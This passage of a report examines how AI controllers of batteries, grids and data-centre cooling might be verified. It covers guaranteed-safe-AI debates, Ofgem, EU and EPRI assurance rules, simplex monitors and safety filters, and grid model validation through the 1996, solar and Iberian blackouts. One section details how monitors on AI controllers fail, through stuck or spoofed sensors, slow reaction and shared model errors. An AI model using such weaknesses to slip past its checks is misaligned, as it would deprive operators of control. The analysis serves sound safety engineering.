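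The real difficulty is the amount of computation. A controller that reads ten sensors, each with 256 possible values, has about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take 38 million years. Voltages and temperatures also vary continuously, so a realistic model has infinitely many states. Practical verifiers deal with both problems by checking whole ranges of values at once, which means some safe controllers fail verification. The battery rule is also overcautious, since it blocks all sales at 14.5 MWh even though selling half a megawatt-hour from there would be safe. If engineers retrain the controller, they can verify the new version before letting it act, which is much easier than predicting whether every future version will be safe.

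Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case, though many cases may be easy. Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" will be incomplete, but this matters less for a controller whose specification is a frequency limit. Young proposes safety bounds enforced by physical mechanisms regardless of what the software does, which would suit electrical equipment well.

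### Moving the work to the model

Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that verifying a controller doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Instead of convincing him that the AI is safe, developers now have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. Some supporters of formal methods describe a similar limit. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* states that proofs provide assurance that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

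An exchange about DNA shows how this happens. Max Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to people, which he thought would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro replied that they meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make any others. This is far more feasible, but it supports Hatfield-Dodds's point, because the proof doesn't cover the biology, which is left to the board.

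Justifying a model of a grid or data centre takes more than checking its predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. Errors can enter through the observations, the stored state, the predicted dynamics, the evaluation of plans, the execution of actions or the feedback that updates the model. For example, a cooling model could predict temperatures perfectly and still lead to overheating if a valve did not open on the controller's command.

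Dickson adds that a buyer needs to know whether the delivered machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, backed by tamper-resistant hardware. This could confirm which software an inverter runs, but not whether the software behaves as the model assumes or whether a fan bearing has worn out.

She replies more broadly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the real world, and that this one makes them explicit so others can examine them. The battery model supports her, because an engineer who reads its equation can see that leakage is missing. A test programme that never left a battery idle for a week would miss leakage too, and its written results might not show the omission. Explicit assumptions help less when the model is too large for anyone to read, or when the reviewers have never heard of the missing mechanism. Someone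 then has to bring in evidence from the real system. Krentsel and colleagues warn that adding AI reviewers won't solve the problem if they all work from the same documents.

AI may make models easier to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent research on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error (the difference between a simplified model and the system it represents). But an error measured under some conditions may be larger under others. The *Singapore Consensus* lists sound abstractions of physical laws among promising research directions, but describes them as still "challenging to construct".

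In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have designed a mechanical lock, formally verified that no one can pick it mechanically, and made at least three copies. The supporter later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because six months had passed without any relevant physical project starting. The lack of progress suggests a lack of effort more than a failed attempt, so it is weak evidence that the task is impossible.

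Moving the work from the controller to the model can still be worthwhile if the model is easier to justify. The battery model clearly is, because engineers can test its one equation and its limits on losses against measurements, but they have no comparable way to inspect a neural network with millions of parameters. A national grid model covers equipment from many manufacturers, some of it running software that the operator cannot see. Justifying that model could take more work than thoroughly testing a single controller. Moving the work would then be worthwhile only if many controllers used the model or if testing could not provide enough assurance.

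## The industry's position: tests, limited authority and a simple backup

A controller may still fail in service, however thoroughly engineers test it. Much of the electricity industry accepts this and tries to limit the damage. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Saman Zonouz, who runs a laboratory on control-system security, describes the aim as a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. On this view, operators sort uses of AI by risk, test each controller in simulation, document the results, restrict what the controller may do, and keep a simpler one ready to take over, but they don't need a proof about the whole system.

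### What regulators and industry bodies ask for

Ofgem's guidance for companies in Great Britain, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), starts from the same observation as Dalrymple, that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". It adds that it may be impossible to determine how uncertain an AI component is. Dalrymple concludes that operators need proofs, whereas Ofgem expects much of the reliability to come from the system around the AI. It asks companies to work out how the AI could fail and to make sure that engineered protection or human intervention can contain the consequences. It also suggests independent checks to detect changes in the AI's behaviour or surroundings, such as a differently built AI, a conventional safety system, or a digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment).

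The guidance creates no new legal duties, but companies' existing licence conditions still apply. Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade body, argued during consultation on the first edition that failing to follow the guidance should not in itself lead to compliance action.

Ofgem is also considering what evidence companies should produce. Its *AI assurance* (2026), a call for views published in June, divides assurance into design, testing, deployment, monitoring and review. Its example techniques include stress tests, attacks by friendly testers, outside audits and incident reports. Formal proof isn't among them, though Ofgem says the list is incomplete. Ofgem reports that the sector lacks a shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient and has few ways to monitor AI in real time. It asks respondents how much rigour safety-critical uses need. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the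 energy sector* proposes good-practice guidance on assurance. For now, a company that wants an AI to control a battery has principles to follow but no figure for how reliable the AI must be.

Companies will soon be able to try such systems in a 12-month pilot, which should begin in late autumn 2026 and include one or more limited rounds of testing, according to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation decision* (2026). Many companies may not want autonomous control yet. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) reports that participants in a July workshop favoured decisions led by people and assisted by AI.

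In the United States, the non-profit research organisation EPRI (2026) launched SAFERai.power in August. The project plans to produce a risk framework with tiers of use and levels of autonomy, evidence templates for both the AI's provider and the company deploying it, and an open-source assessment tool. Its more than 25 founding members include the grid operators PJM and MISO, the reliability body NERC, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Tiers make sense because an engineer can catch a bad demand forecast before acting on it, but may have no time to stop a bad command to a battery. EPRI has announced the categories but not their contents, so it is not yet known whether the highest tier will require a limit on the failure rate or only simulations and documents.

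DNV, which sells assurance services, published the position paper *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust* in May 2026. It defines digital trust as justified confidence, of a kind relevant to regulators, that a system will behave predictably, stay under control and serve the public interest throughout its life. The paper reports that a lack of confidence in data, models and governance is one of the main reasons AI projects don't get beyond pilots. According to OGN News' *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital*, the paper's more specific demands include explicit guardrails, a way for people to override the AI, and continuous audits of adaptive systems by regulators.

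DNV would profit from continuous audits, but such audits do suit equipment whose software keeps changing. A separate DNV paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, claims that methods for managing AI risk already exist, but that companies must apply them continuously and to the whole system. Human override is less convincing as a general safeguard because people react too slowly for a frequency event.

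The European Union has gone further and put requirements into law. Annex III of its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in the supply of electricity or in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes data-centre services. Recital 55 describes such components as ones that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. By that description, an AI that disconnects an overheating transformer would qualify, but one that sells a battery's energy might not. However, the definition in Article 3 also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so lawyers could disagree about whether the battery's AI qualifies.

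The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The Act doesn't require a mathematical proof, and for infrastructure uses the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

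### Fixed limits on the AI

The simplest way to restrict an AI is to fix the range of commands that the equipment will accept. Suppose an operator lets an AI move the output of a 50 MW battery by at most 5 MW either side of a schedule, and a simple device between the AI and the battery enforces this limit. If 28 such batteries ran the same faulty software and all swung from one extreme to the other at once, the grid would have to absorb a change of 280 MW. Without the limit, they could swing from full export to full import, a change of 2,800 MW, which is twice the loss when the Viking Link cable tripped.

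Showing that the limit holds requires no world model, which puts it at level 5 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. Engineers need some knowledge of the grid to decide that 280 MW is tolerable, but much less than they would need to predict the effect of each command.

Fixed limits have two drawbacks. The AI can now adjust output by only a tenth of the battery's capacity, which reduces what it can earn. The limit also applies to power, while the danger may be running out of stored energy. With losses of a tenth, exporting an extra 5 MW uses 5.5 MWh an hour. If the schedule leaves 10 MWh above the amount reserved for emergencies, the AI could use up that surplus in under two hours without breaking the limit. A better safeguard would depend on the battery's current charge, giving the AI more freedom when the battery is full and less when it is nearly empty.

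### One cycle of the simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, set out such a safeguard in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his simplex design, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks that a simple backup controller could still recover it. The monitor hands control to the backup before the complex controller takes any action from which the backup might be unable to recover the system. This is the closed loop that Ammann proposes, and it also fits Ofgem's advice.

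In a hypothetical data centre, the air entering the servers must stay at or below 32°C. An AI chooses a new cooling setting every minute and saves electricity by running the cooling as gently as it can. The backup orders full cooling. In the model of the data centre, the air warms by at most 0.5°C a minute whatever the AI does, and it may keep warming at that rate for three minutes after the backup takes over, while the pumps and chillers speed up. The air then cools. The backup can therefore recover from any temperature up to 30.5°C, since three more minutes of warming would bring the air to 32°C.

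One control cycle runs as follows:

1. The sensor reads 29.6°C. It is accurate to within 0.2°C, so the true temperature is between 29.4 and 29.8°C.
2. The AI proposes a lower fan speed for the next minute.
3. The monitor calculates the highest temperature that the model allows at the end of that minute, which is 29.8 + 0.5 = 30.3°C.
4. Because 30.3°C is below 30.5°C, the backup could still recover, and the monitor sends the AI's command to the fans.
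5. A minute later, the monitor compares the new reading with the prediction. A reading above 30.5°C would mean that the true temperature was above 30.3°C, so either the model or the sensor must be wrong. The monitor would then raise an alarm and switch to the backup.
6. If the new reading is 30.0°C, it agrees with the model, but the true temperature could be 30.2°C. Another minute under the AI could bring it to 30.7°C, which is too high for a guaranteed recovery. The backup takes over now, and the air peaks at 31.7°C or less.

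In general, let $S$ be the set of safe states and $R$ the set of recoverable ones, from which the backup keeps the system in $S$ from then on. At the start of cycle $k$, the measurements narrow the system's state down to a set $\hat X_k$. Write $F_t(\hat X_k, u)$ for all the states that the model allows after time $t$ under action $u$, and $\Delta$ for the length of a cycle. The monitor accepts the AI's action $u_k^{AI}$ only if

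$$F_t(\hat X_k, u_k^{AI}) \subseteq S \ \text{ for all } t \in [0, \Delta], \quad \text{and} \quad F_\Delta(\hat X_k, u_k^{AI}) \subseteq R$$

If a cycle starts in a recoverable state, either the AI's action leads to another recoverable state or the backup takes over from the current one. The guarantee therefore carries over from each cycle to the next without anyone having to verify the AI's neural network. The check takes time, so the monitor has to start checking each action before the previous one has finished, which is one reason to look at least two cycles ahead.

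The industry and the proponents of guaranteed safe AI could install the same equipment in this data centre but would justify the 30.5°C threshold differently. The proponents would derive it from a model with proven error limits, while the industry would rely on simulations, trials of the cooling plant and an allowance for error.

### Black-box simplex and safety filters

The original design requires engineers to work out in advance every state from which the backup can recover. This is easy for a rule such as "full cooling", but very hard for a backup that is a complicated optimiser. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022). Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on their architecture for its two-step check of recoverability.

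In the black-box version, the backup writes a new plan in every cycle. The monitor takes the AI's proposed action $u$, adds the backup's planned actions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, and calculates the possible states after each action:

$$X_1 = F_\Delta(\hat X, u), \qquad X_{i+1} = F_\Delta(X_i, b_i)$$

The monitor accepts the AI's action if the system stays in $S$ throughout and $X_{N+1}$ lies in a set $T$ of states where the system can safely remain. In a data centre, $T$ could contain the states with idle servers and cooling at full power. The monitor saves the plan whenever it accepts an action. When it rejects one, it follows the plan saved in the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. A bad plan from the backup therefore does no harm as long as the monitor's calculations and model are right.

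This version can also be less cautious. In step 6 above, the monitor ended the AI's control because it assumed the worst possible warming. Suppose the software scheduling the computing jobs can commit to a load that limits warming to 0.3°C a minute for the next four minutes. The highest predicted temperature is then 30.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 31.4°C, so the AI can continue. The guarantee now depends on the scheduler keeping that commitment. Power grids are harder because they have no equivalent of idle servers, so $T$ would have to consist of states in which the grid keeps running with enough reserves.

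Both versions either accept the AI's action or replace it completely. A *safety filter* changes it as little as possible:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u^{AI}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_t(\hat X, u) \subseteq S \ \text{ for all } t \in [0, \Delta], \quad F_\Delta(\hat X, u) \subseteq R$$

For the hypothetical battery from the first section, $R$ contains every state with at least 13.75 MWh stored. The original rule blocks all sales below 14.67 MWh. If the battery holds 14.5 MWh and the AI commands 50 MW, a filter would allow 40.9 MW for one minute, because that output and its losses use 0.75 MWh, leaving 13.75 MWh. The filter recovers some of the income lost under the original rule. *GridAnchor* repairs unsafe commands on a similar principle.

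A filter this permissive could let the battery's output drop from 40.9 MW to zero in one minute. Engineers can make the drop more gradual by limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks. If the battery may use at most a quarter of its remaining margin each minute, the filter allows 10.2 MW with 14.5 MWh stored, and full output only above about 17.4 MWh. This makes operation smoother but gives up some sales that would have been safe. The filter also needs its own backup, because a fault may leave no safe action.

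### How the handover can fail

The same error may affect both the AI and its backup. Suppose dirt in the data centre's heat exchangers makes the air keep warming for five minutes after the backup takes over, instead of three. If the backup took over at 30.5°C, the air would then reach 33°C. The monitor might never detect this by comparing readings with predictions, because the AI runs the cooling gently and the dirt matters only at full power. The digital twin Ofgem suggests would help only if engineers built and calibrated it separately from the monitor's model. Running the backup regularly on the real plant is a more direct check.

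A monitor can also be too slow. After the 1,400 MW loss discussed in the first section, frequency could fall at 0.34 Hz per second. A monitor that takes one reading a second and waits for two abnormal ones, to avoid false alarms, could take two seconds to react, by which time the frequency could have dropped by 0.68 Hz, well past the limit of 49.5 Hz. Ten readings a second would be fast enough, but that is about 315 million readings a year. If one in a million is wrong, a monitor that acts on a single abnormal reading would hand over control by mistake almost every day. Waiting for three abnormal readings in a row would add only 0.2 seconds and would prevent nearly all of these false alarms if the errors were independent, but a failing sensor usually gives many wrong readings in a row.

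The cooling example allowed for a sensor error of 0.2°C, but a broken sensor can be wrong by any amount. If it sticks at 29°C, the monitor will approve every command, and the real temperature could pass 32°C in just over six minutes. Using the middle reading from three sensors protects against one broken sensor, but not against an attacker who can change all three readings. Zonouz's laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can cause errors in AI systems, and the same data can cause the same errors in a monitor. An independent measurement would help. In a data centre, the monitor could compare the electricity the servers use with the heat the cooling water carries away, since a large difference means that heat is building up somewhere.

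Even a correct handover can cause trouble elsewhere on the grid. If 28 batteries are each exporting 50 MW and a single faulty software update makes all their monitors switch to a backup that stops sales, the grid loses 1,400 MW, as much as it lost with Viking Link. Each battery could instead reduce its output steadily over five minutes, but that would use another 2.29 MWh. The handover would therefore have to begin earlier, and the AI could sell at full power only above 16.96 MWh, compared with 14.67 MWh before.

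Something similar happened with data centres in July 2024. Repeated faults on a power line in the eastern United States caused them to move about 1,500 MW of load to backup supplies at almost the same time, according to an incident review by NERC. The switch protected the servers but left the grid with that much excess generation. A separate proof for each data centre would not have revealed this danger, because it came from all of them switching together.

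Frequent switching is another risk. If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the temperature falls below the threshold, the AI may warm the room again, and the monitor will have to take over a few minutes later. Control theorists have shown that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if it is stable under each one alone. Engineers can reduce this risk by returning control only after a minimum time and once the temperature is well below the threshold, say at 28°C.

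A human backup can also get worse over time. Ofgem's guidance warns that staff can lose skills when AI is introduced. An operator who hasn't balanced the grid by hand for two years may be a much weaker backup than an operator who took part in the original safety assessment was at the time.

### Tests on power equipment

Damare, Roy and colleagues tested a simplex design in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022). A microgrid is a small local network that can run separately from the main grid. Theirs used a neural-network controller trained by trial and error and a conventional controller as backup. They proved the backup safe with a barrier function, then derived the switching condition from the same function. They simulated the microgrid in RTDS, a detailed real-time simulator that utilities use to study equipment. The design kept the microgrid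 safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network, and the switching condition was not overly cautious. This is good evidence that the monitor can be fast enough and that the AI doesn't have to be trustworthy. But the test could not reveal any physical mechanism that the simulator leaves out.

There is better physical evidence for simple controllers alone. NESO's Dynamic Containment rule would be a natural backup for an AI, and batteries have shown this response in NESO's physical tests and in the two cable failures described in the first section. Those events tested the fixed response but not a handover from an AI that had just been selling energy. Google's cooling controller is a closer example of an AI with a simple backup because it can hand control back to conventional automation, although it controls cooling equipment rather than a grid.

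An operator could collect more evidence by testing the backup repeatedly. In the data-centre example, engineers could let the air warm to a safe 28°C, order full cooling and record how much further the temperature rises. If it never rises by more than 1.5°C in 20 trials under varied conditions, they can be 95% confident that larger rises would happen less than about 14% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a larger rise, or one a day for ten months. The results would remain useful when the company replaces its AI, as long as the cooling plant stays the same. A national grid operator cannot arrange 300 large failures to test its backup, so for the rarest and most serious events even the industry's approach depends on a model.

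## How accurate power-grid models are

Engineers use different models to predict whether a power line will overload and whether a solar plant will keep running through a lightning strike, because an overload develops over minutes and a strike is over in a fraction of a second. No simulation can follow a whole grid in the finest detail, so a guarantee about a grid depends on which events the verifier's model can represent.

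### Three levels of detail

Most grid studies use one of three kinds of model. The sizes and time steps below are typical values.

| Model | Time step | Size of network | Main uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state power flow | None (a single snapshot) | A whole interconnected grid, with tens of thousands of nodes | Line loading, steady voltages, effects of outages | Everything between one steady state and the next |
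| Dynamic simulation | A few milliseconds | A whole interconnected grid, for tens of seconds | Frequency dips, swings between generators, voltage recovery | The shape of the voltage wave, and equipment that reacts to it |
| Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation | 1 to 50 microseconds | One plant up to a region, with hundreds or a few thousand nodes | Inverter controls, short circuits, protection | Most of the surrounding grid, and slow processes |

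A power-flow model represents the grid as nodes, mostly substations, with lines between them. An engineer enters the power that each generator supplies and each area consumes, and a computer finds the voltages at which everything balances. The calculation tracks two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts, does useful work. Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment within every cycle and delivers no net energy, but it has a large effect on voltage. At node $i$:

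$$P_i = V_i \sum_k V_k\,(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik} + B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik})$$

$$Q_i = V_i \sum_k V_k\,(G_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik} - B_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik})$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the active and reactive power entering the network at node $i$. $V_i$ is the size of the voltage there, and $\theta_{ik}$ is the angle by which the voltage wave at node $i$ leads the one at node $k$. $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ depend on the electrical properties of the lines. The computer starts with a guess and corrects it until both equations hold at every node.

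On a line with little resistance, the flow of active power is proportional to $\sin\theta$. Engineers often replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, which makes the equations linear and fast to solve. This overstates the flow by 0.5% at an angle of 10° and by about 9% at 40°. Linear models are therefore least accurate on heavily loaded lines, where accuracy matters most.

A power-flow model can show that the grid has an acceptable steady state after a power station fails, but not that the grid will reach it. Dynamic simulation adds the missing period:

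$$\dot x = f(x, y), \qquad 0 = g(x, y)$$

Here $x$ contains quantities that take time to change, such as the speed of a turbine. The voltages $y$ adjust instantly, and $g$ contains the power-flow equations. For a generator with stored energy $E_i$, one component of $f$ gives $\dot f_i = f_0 (P_i^{mech} - P_i^{elec})/2E_i$. This is the first section's formula for the initial fall in frequency, applied to a single machine. Distant generators can swing against each other, as if springs connected them. The grid recovers if the swings die away and may break apart if they grow.

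Most dynamic simulations use *positive-sequence* models. These assume that the grid's three phases are balanced and that the voltage remains a smooth wave, so they describe the voltage at each node with just two numbers, its size and angle. This works well for heavy spinning machines. But an inverter samples the wave thousands of times a second and can shut down in less than one cycle in response to distortion that a positive-sequence model leaves out.

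EMT simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms in each phase. Simulating 20 seconds takes 400,000 steps at 50 microseconds each, compared with 5,000 at 4 milliseconds, and each EMT step requires more computation. Engineers therefore use EMT simulation for one region and replace the rest of the grid with a simple equivalent. Manufacturers often supply their part of the model as compiled code to keep their designs confidential.

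Engineers still need generic, equipment-specific and electromagnetic transient (EMT) models. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North America's grids, considers generic models from a standard library good enough for modelling a whole interconnection, but recommends equipment-specific ones for detailed reliability studies (NERC, 2025). In the NERC presentation *IBR Modeling Update*, Quint advises engineers to compare a plant's EMT model with the manufacturer's positive-sequence model, then compare the manufacturer's model with the generic one, and explain any differences. An EMT model can still be wrong if its settings don't match those of the installed equipment.

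### Estimating the present state

A simulation needs a starting point, and operators cannot measure every voltage and flow perfectly. They use *state estimation* to find the set of voltages that best fits all the readings. If $z_j$ is reading $j$, $h_j(x)$ is the value it should have when the grid is in state $x$, and $\sigma_j$ is the meter's typical error, the estimate is

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \sum_j \left(\frac{z_j - h_j(x)}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

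Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters read 100 MW in, and 60 and 46 MW out, so they disagree by 6 MW. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is 102 MW in, and 58 and 44 MW out. A correction of 2 MW may be normal. If the first outgoing meter had read 90 MW, each correction would have been 12 MW, a sign that something was broken. The software would then need readings from neighbouring substations to identify the faulty meter.

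State estimation keeps the power-flow model close to reality by comparing it with measurements every few minutes. It estimates steady voltages and flows, but not relay settings or the internal state of an inverter. Its estimates can also be wrong if someone has recorded a closed switch as open, because the software then uses the equations of a different network. And $\sigma_j$ is only a typical error, while a proof needs a limit that the error never exceeds.

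Operators use the estimate to test whether the grid could withstand the loss of any single component, which they call the *N−1* test. Every few minutes, software removes each line, transformer and generator on a list, one at a time, solves the power flow again and reports any overloads or unacceptable voltages. A linear formula can quickly pick out the cases that need a full solution. If lines $l$ and $k$ carry $f_l$ and $f_k$, and a share $d_{lk}$ of the flow on $k$ moves to $l$ when $k$ fails, then line $l$ will carry

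$$f_l' = f_l + d_{lk} f_k$$

For example, a line rated at 1,000 MW might be carrying 700 MW. If a nearby line carrying 1,300 MW failed and a quarter of its power moved to the first line, that line would carry 1,025 MW. The operator can prevent this overload by changing the output of some power stations in advance.

Some control rooms also run dynamic simulations of the most dangerous faults. The basic N−1 test assumes that the rest of the equipment works as expected, so it can miss a blackout in which one failure causes another.

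### Replaying the blackout of August 1996

Model validation usually starts with individual plants. In a staged test, engineers change a generator's voltage setting slightly, record the response and adjust the model until it matches. The test is safe and repeatable, but the change is usually too small to trigger the protection systems that matter in an emergency. Replaying a real disturbance can provide stronger evidence. Engineers feed the voltage and frequency recorded at a plant into its model and compare the calculated power with the measured power. They can also replay the disturbance in a model of the whole grid, though two errors may then cancel out and go unnoticed.

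*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) replays that day's blackout in western North America for the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest. A line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines, loading some to 115% of their thermal ratings. About five minutes later, a relay failure disconnected a second line and a third sagged into a tree.

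Thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant then began to disconnect because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between the north and south of the grid about every four seconds. The swings grew, and just over a minute later the main lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid split into four parts, with 30,390 MW of demand and 7.49 million customers cut off.

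When the three engineers simulated the same events with the standard model of the western grid, the swings died away, voltages did not decay, and the frequency fell only 60% as far as it had in reality. Planners had relied on that model, and CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) notes that they expected the grid to recover from such conditions.

Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

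1. The old model kept the power on a direct-current link to California constant. The link's real controls had reached their limits as the voltage fell, and the link began to make the swings worse.
2. They added the automatic system that raises output at selected power stations after a loss. Dynamic simulations usually leave it out, but in 1996 it put more load on lines that were already under stress.
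3. They stopped large steam turbines from responding quickly to low frequency, because boilers can take minutes to respond. This made the simulated frequency match the recording very closely.
4. They represented the voltage controls of hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River, along with limits on the reactive power that other plants supplied.
5. They replaced a simple model of demand with one that included motors, since people were running air conditioners and irrigation pumps that Saturday.

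The revised model reproduced the blackout well. Just before the grid split, the recorded swings had a frequency of 0.217 Hz and a damping of −7.62%, compared with 0.208 Hz and −6.35% in the simulation. Negative damping means that each swing is larger than the last, by about 60% in the recording and 50% in the simulation. After five swings at those rates, the recorded swings would be 11 times as large and the simulated ones about 7 times.

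None of the five changes required new physics, which partly supports Dalrymple's premise that scientists understand how grids work. The standard model failed because it described the equipment and its controls incorrectly. But the engineers already knew how the grid had behaved when they made the changes. They changed the model of demand because the simulation still had too much damping, and a different combination of changes might have matched equally well. The evidence for the revised model would be stronger if it had predicted the next disturbance without further changes.

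### Solar plants that disconnected

Twenty years later, operators ran into a problem with newer equipment. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a transmission line. Relays cleared the short circuit as intended, but the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar output. NERC's investigators found that inverters producing about 700 MW had misread the distorted voltage wave as a frequency below 57 Hz and shut down. The actual frequency never fell below 59.8 Hz. Most of the other inverters stopped supplying current because the voltage had dipped, a response called momentary cessation.

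The models of the western grid did not reflect this behaviour, so planning studies overestimated how much solar power would remain available after a fault. Engineers could add momentary cessation to a positive-sequence model because it depends on the size of the voltage, but they couldn't reproduce the frequency misreading from first principles because such a model doesn't represent the distorted wave that caused it.

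A similar event occurred near Odessa, Texas, on 9 May 2021. After relays cleared another fault normally, the Texas grid lost more than 1,100 MW of solar output, some of it from plants up to 200 miles away, according to NERC's *May/June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*. The causes varied, with some inverters losing track of the grid's voltage wave and others disconnecting because they measured too high a voltage. A planning study that assumed the plants would keep running would have missed almost the entire loss.

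In June 2022, another disturbance near Odessa involved about 1,700 MW of inverter-based resources. Some inverters reacted to high current and others to a sudden shift in the angle of the voltage. The Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit association of grid engineers, reports in *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that neither the positive-sequence nor the EMT model of any affected plant reproduced its behaviour. NERC's report leaves open whether some of the EMT models could have reproduced it. The evidence against the positive-sequence models is therefore stronger, but engineers cannot assume that an EMT model of a plant is right just because it is more detailed.

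NERC analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based resources unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. About 10,000 MW of that reduction came from disturbances between 2020 and 2024.

Texas's grid operator reported that no such event in 2025 reached 500 MW, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). This is some sign of improvement, but one year is a short record, and the size of an event depends partly on where faults happen. The minutes also describe plant controllers interfering with turbines and inverters after measuring frequency incorrectly during faults, and individual wind turbines disconnecting because of failed backup power supplies or vibration sensors, whose faults a model of the grid's physics would not normally include.

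### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, and that the cascade took about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. It published their final report in March 2026 and summarises the findings in *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

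The panel found that the cause was a combination of oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and rapid reductions in output. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. Absorbing reactive power holds voltage down, so when a generator that is absorbing it disconnects, voltage rises further and may cause the next generator to disconnect. Cutting a plant's output can also raise voltage if the plant keeps its reactive power in a fixed proportion to its active power, because it then absorbs less reactive power.

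ENTSO-E's summary shows a limit of validating models by replaying past blackouts. No previous blackout in continental Europe's main grid had included a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage, so a model could have reproduced every earlier blackout there correctly without being tested on this mechanism. The summary doesn't compare the blackout with an earlier simulation, so it isn't direct evidence of a model error like the one in 1996.

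The day of the blackout was also fairly ordinary. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain-Portugal blackout* reports that solar output was similar to previous days and wind output was within its recent range. A guarantee limited to normal weather would have covered these conditions, but it would also have needed to cover the settings and responses of the plants connected at the time.

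The cascade confirms that a safety specification needs an upper voltage limit as well as a lower one, but limiting voltage only on the transmission network might not be enough. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, the final report found that small solar plants can be sensitive to high voltage even when transmission-side voltage is acceptable. A controller could therefore keep every specified voltage within range and still lose generation at places the specification doesn't cover.

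### Errors in the plant data

A replay can show that a plant's model is wrong, but someone then has to find the wrong setting. NERC asked plant owners for their equipment settings. For 150 inverter-based plants, it compared the answers with the values in the model files that the owners supplied and in the models that planners use for the whole interconnection. The table shows the share of cases in which the values matched.

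| Setting | Equipment and owner's model file | Equipment and interconnection model | Owner's typed model value and model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% | 96% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% | 69% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% | 69% |
| Frequency at which low-frequency response starts | 42% | 35% | 54% |
| Frequency at which high-frequency response starts | 40% | 33% | 51% |
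| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 27% | 93% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 37% | 95% |

The last column helps separate clerical errors from modelling errors. Owners typed their model values into a worksheet and also supplied the corresponding files, so the two should always have matched. For the frequency at which high-frequency response starts, they matched only 51% of the time. Typing errors or different units could explain some of the other mismatches in the frequency settings. They are less likely to explain the mismatches in the voltage settings, which determine when an inverter changes its behaviour during a fault. For those settings, the typed values and files agreed in at least 93% of cases, but the equipment and the interconnection model agreed in only 27% and 37%.

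The percentages do not show how large the errors are. A small difference in a voltage threshold counts as a mismatch, just like a large one, even though it may have little effect on the grid. But many owners needed help from manufacturers or consultants to supply even basic settings, and NERC had to extend its deadline because so few responded. Owners who never replied may have worse records.

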